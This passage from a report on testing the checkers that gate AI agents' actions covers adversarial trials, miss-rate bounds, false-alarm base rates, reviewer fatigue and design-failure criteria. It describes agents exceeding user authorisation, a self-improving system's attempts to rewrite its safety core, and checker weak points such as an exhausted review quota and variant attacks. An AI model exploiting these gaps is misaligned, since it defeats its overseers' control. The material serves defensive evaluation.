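A model can differ from the program it describes, so they also checked one function in the program itself on every possible input. The function belongs to a *circuit breaker*, which stops sending requests to the kernel after repeated failures. Its inputs are the breaker's state (normal, tripped, or testing whether the kernel has recovered), whether a waiting period has ended, and whether a trial request is already under way, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. The function refuses in four of them, two where the breaker has tripped and the waiting period is still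 running, and two where the breaker is testing and a trial request is already under way.

The proof is complete, but it covers only a very small function. The code that verifies signatures, keeps the log and evaluates the policy has only been through ordinary tests. A kernel that answered "allow" to every request would also satisfy the rule, because the rule only covers cases where no valid answer arrives. For the delivery robot, a designer could similarly prove that the wheels never turn without a current pass, and that the checker never issues one when its computed arrival time is under 9 seconds, but the proof could not show that the radar detects every car.

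### Testing under assumed compromise

A tester might try to get the planner to do something harmful and see whether the checker stops it. Fokou first tried this with three language models. All three refused every harmful request, even with the checker switched off, so the trials did not test the checker. A smaller model complied in a brief manual test.

Fokou therefore took the planner out of the test and sent harmful actions directly to the checker, so the checker got no credit for the planner's good behaviour. He calls this *assume-compromise evaluation*.

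Much of a system's resistance to attack can come from the planner rather than the checker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation of the AI company's coding agent, whose actions are reviewed by a checker called auto mode. The evaluators hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read and ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09 per cent without any safeguards. At that rate, 720 attempts would be expected to produce less than one success even without a checker, so the result is mainly evidence about the models.

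Fokou's test contained 280 harmful actions, including disguised commands, harmful sequences of harmless-looking steps and attacks on the checker. He ran it at two settings, along with 50 harmless actions:

| Setting | Harmful actions blocked (of 280) | Harmless actions blocked (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 | 0 |
| Strictest | 280 | 18 |

The default setting skips the trained classifier for seven types of action, such as writing a file or sending an email, and passes them to the second language model. The classifier learned to recognise malicious instructions in text rather than harmful actions, and it caused 14 of the 18 false alarms.

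The second language model misjudged all three of the actions missed at the default setting. It sees only the proposed action, not the conversation or the user's request, but whether deleting a temporary file is harmful can depend on what the user asked for. Missing context also contributed to the other four false alarms.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic also tried a version that didn't see the user's messages, which missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

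Fokou's figures have another weakness. After early runs exposed gaps in the rules, he added new rules and 17 new patterns before the run he reports. The 277 blocks therefore partly measure how well the repaired rules fit cases he already knew about. A fairer test keeps some attacks back from the developer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from, then retested the repaired checker on a set Anthropic never saw. The repair generalised only partly, as the checker now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught.

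A tester should also try the checker in its weakest state, when the second language model has used up its calls for the day. Parallax allows that model 100 calls a day by default. Fokou argues that the system stays safe on the first two stages alone, but those stages settled only 206 of the 280 attacks. Rerunning all 280 in this state would test his claim.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested their kernel on a replica of a system that improves its own code. They replaced its usual improvement routine with an adversary that repeatedly tried to rewrite the safety-critical core, mixing these attempts with harmless changes to other parts. Of 1,000 proposed changes, the kernel refused all 704 that targeted the core and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the kill switch on, it correctly refused a further 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones.

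The test assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key. It recorded the kernel's decisions but did not confirm that approved changes took lasting effect. A stricter test would compare the core's files before and after, because a change the kernel refused could still have been made by another route. Dobrin and Chmiel have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live system or established how the kernel behaves under sustained overload.

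### What zero failures supports

Suppose that each harmful action has the same chance *p* of getting through, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the 95 per cent upper bound by setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, more than 95 per cent of tests this size would produce at least one failure. Drug regulators use the same approximation for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

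| Test | Errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, attempts on the core allowed | 0 of 704 | 0.4% |
| Kernel, harmless changes refused | 0 of 296 | 1.0% |
| Parallax at its strictest, harmful actions passed | 0 of 280 | 1.1% |
| Parallax by default, harmful actions passed | 3 of 280 | 2.7% |
| Parallax by default, harmless actions blocked | 0 of 50 | 6% |

The fourth row uses the general formula, which allows for failures. The upper bounds on the miss rates for Parallax's two settings are less than two percentage points apart, even though "98.9 per cent" and "100 per cent" look very different.

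These bounds assume that the trials are independent, which is doubtful here. Dobrin and Chmiel list five parts of the core that their adversary attacked. If the kernel recognises each part by its name, repeated attempts on the same part add little evidence. Treating the test as five independent trials would raise the upper bound from 0.4 per cent to 45 per cent. The adversary did vary its methods, so the appropriate figure is somewhere in between, but the count of 704 alone does not determine it. Similarly, if each of Anthropic's 72 scenarios counts as one trial, the upper bound for that test rises from 0.4 to 4 per cent.

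The bounds also apply only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose a checker always misses one kind of harmful plan in 1,000 and catches all the others. A test of 704 kinds drawn at random has about an even chance of including none that the checker misses. A planner that searches for such a kind may still find one, so a tester learns more from 50 attempts that adapt to earlier verdicts than from another 700 random ones.

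When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. A designer can ask the same questions about a test of the checker, counting kinds of attack instead of patients.

### Counting false alarms on ordinary work

Harmful actions are usually rare in deployment, so the false-alarm rate matters more than it appears to in a test. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and the checker misses 1 per cent of harmful actions and blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It blocks the harmful action on 99 days out of 100, but it also blocks about 50 harmless actions every day, so only about one block in 50 is correct.

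In general, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

share of blocks that are correct = *h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*]

| Checker | False blocks per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% misses, 0.5% false alarms | 50 | 2% |
| No misses, 0.5% false alarms | 50 | 2% |
| 1% misses, 0.05% false alarms | 5 | 17% |
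| 1% misses, 0.01% false alarms | 1 | 50% |

Eliminating misses hardly changes the share, because there is only one harmful action a day to catch. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of such software, and expected everyone to stop responding once only 2 per cent of alarms were real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear idea how low the rate must be.

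A false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent is realistic for a good checker. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic measured 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real actions by its staff. The checker's fast first stage blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reviews everything the first flagged and releases most of it. The second stage also releases some dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, it raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The higher figure represents only 9 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

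Fokou's 50 harmless actions are too few to show that false blocks are rare, because an upper bound of 6 per cent would still allow nearly 600 a day in the example. To show that the rate is below 0.5 per cent, a tester needs about 600 harmless actions with no false blocks. The tester should draw these actions from real work, because a list written for the test tends to leave out the unusual but legitimate actions that checkers block. Parallax's strictest setting would block about 3,600 harmless actions a day if its false-block rate of 36 per cent held in the example.

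### What rare harm does to reviewers

If a person reviews the 51 blocks each day and releases the mistaken ones, the reviewer can undo the checker's work. People searching for rare targets tend to miss them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the share of images containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. A reviewer who wrongly released 30 per cent of harmful actions would raise the system's overall miss rate from 1 per cent to about 31 per cent:

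0.01 + 0.99 × 0.30 ≈ 0.31

Reading a command is different from searching an image, and people may be even worse at it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the automated checker caught 89 per cent. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests caught about 5 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. Still, Anthropic's ordinary users approve 97 per cent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

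One remedy is to show people fewer cases. When the checker blocks an action, Anthropic's agent looks for another way to proceed, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Blocking a harmless action therefore usually leads to just one retry, although the limit has to account for repeated attempts at the same harmful goal.

Another remedy is to add known harmful cases to the reviewer's queue. Airport scanners already do this by inserting images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that this improves detection. Students looking for a rare letter T among Ls found it more often when the experimenters mixed in extra trials that always contained a T. When the students had to look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often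 it appeared in the extra trials. Test cases about deleted files may therefore do little for a reviewer's ability to spot a leaked password, but they still let the operator measure each reviewer's miss rate.

### Watching the system in use

Some faults appear only after release. Dobrin and Chmiel translated their kernel from one programming language to another. Before switching to the new version, they sent 1,000 generated requests to both versions and got identical results. After release, they began replaying a full set of test requests against the live system every day. The first run found nine differences that a sampled check had missed, some of which affected the kernel's decisions.

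A designer can run similar checks on the boundary itself. During each startup, Parallax's planning process tries several actions that should be impossible, such as writing a file outside its enclosure. If any of them succeeds, the system does not finish starting. Dobrin and Chmiel's system also looks for actions that bypassed the expected checkpoints, which would reveal an unlisted path around the checker.

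Data on harm during deployment are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 2.4 per cent of those with the automated checker and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A language model graded the harm, and both figures exclude sessions that the monitoring failed to flag.

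The tests also have to run again whenever the planner changes, since that can change the conditional miss rate.

### Findings that should fail a design

Any one of these findings is enough to send a design back:

- The planner can act while the checker is switched off, overloaded or out of time.
- An action has taken effect without a matching approval in the log.
- The planner can write to the checker's rules, its log or the fallback.
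- The harmful actions never reached the checker in testing, because the planner refused to propose them.
- The checker blocks the attacks its designers repaired it against, but misses close variants that they had not seen.
- The fallback is unsafe in some state where the checker can issue a block.
- Nobody has measured false alarms on real work, or the measured rate would give reviewers more blocks than they can examine.
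- Reviewers release known harmful test cases almost as readily as harmless ones.
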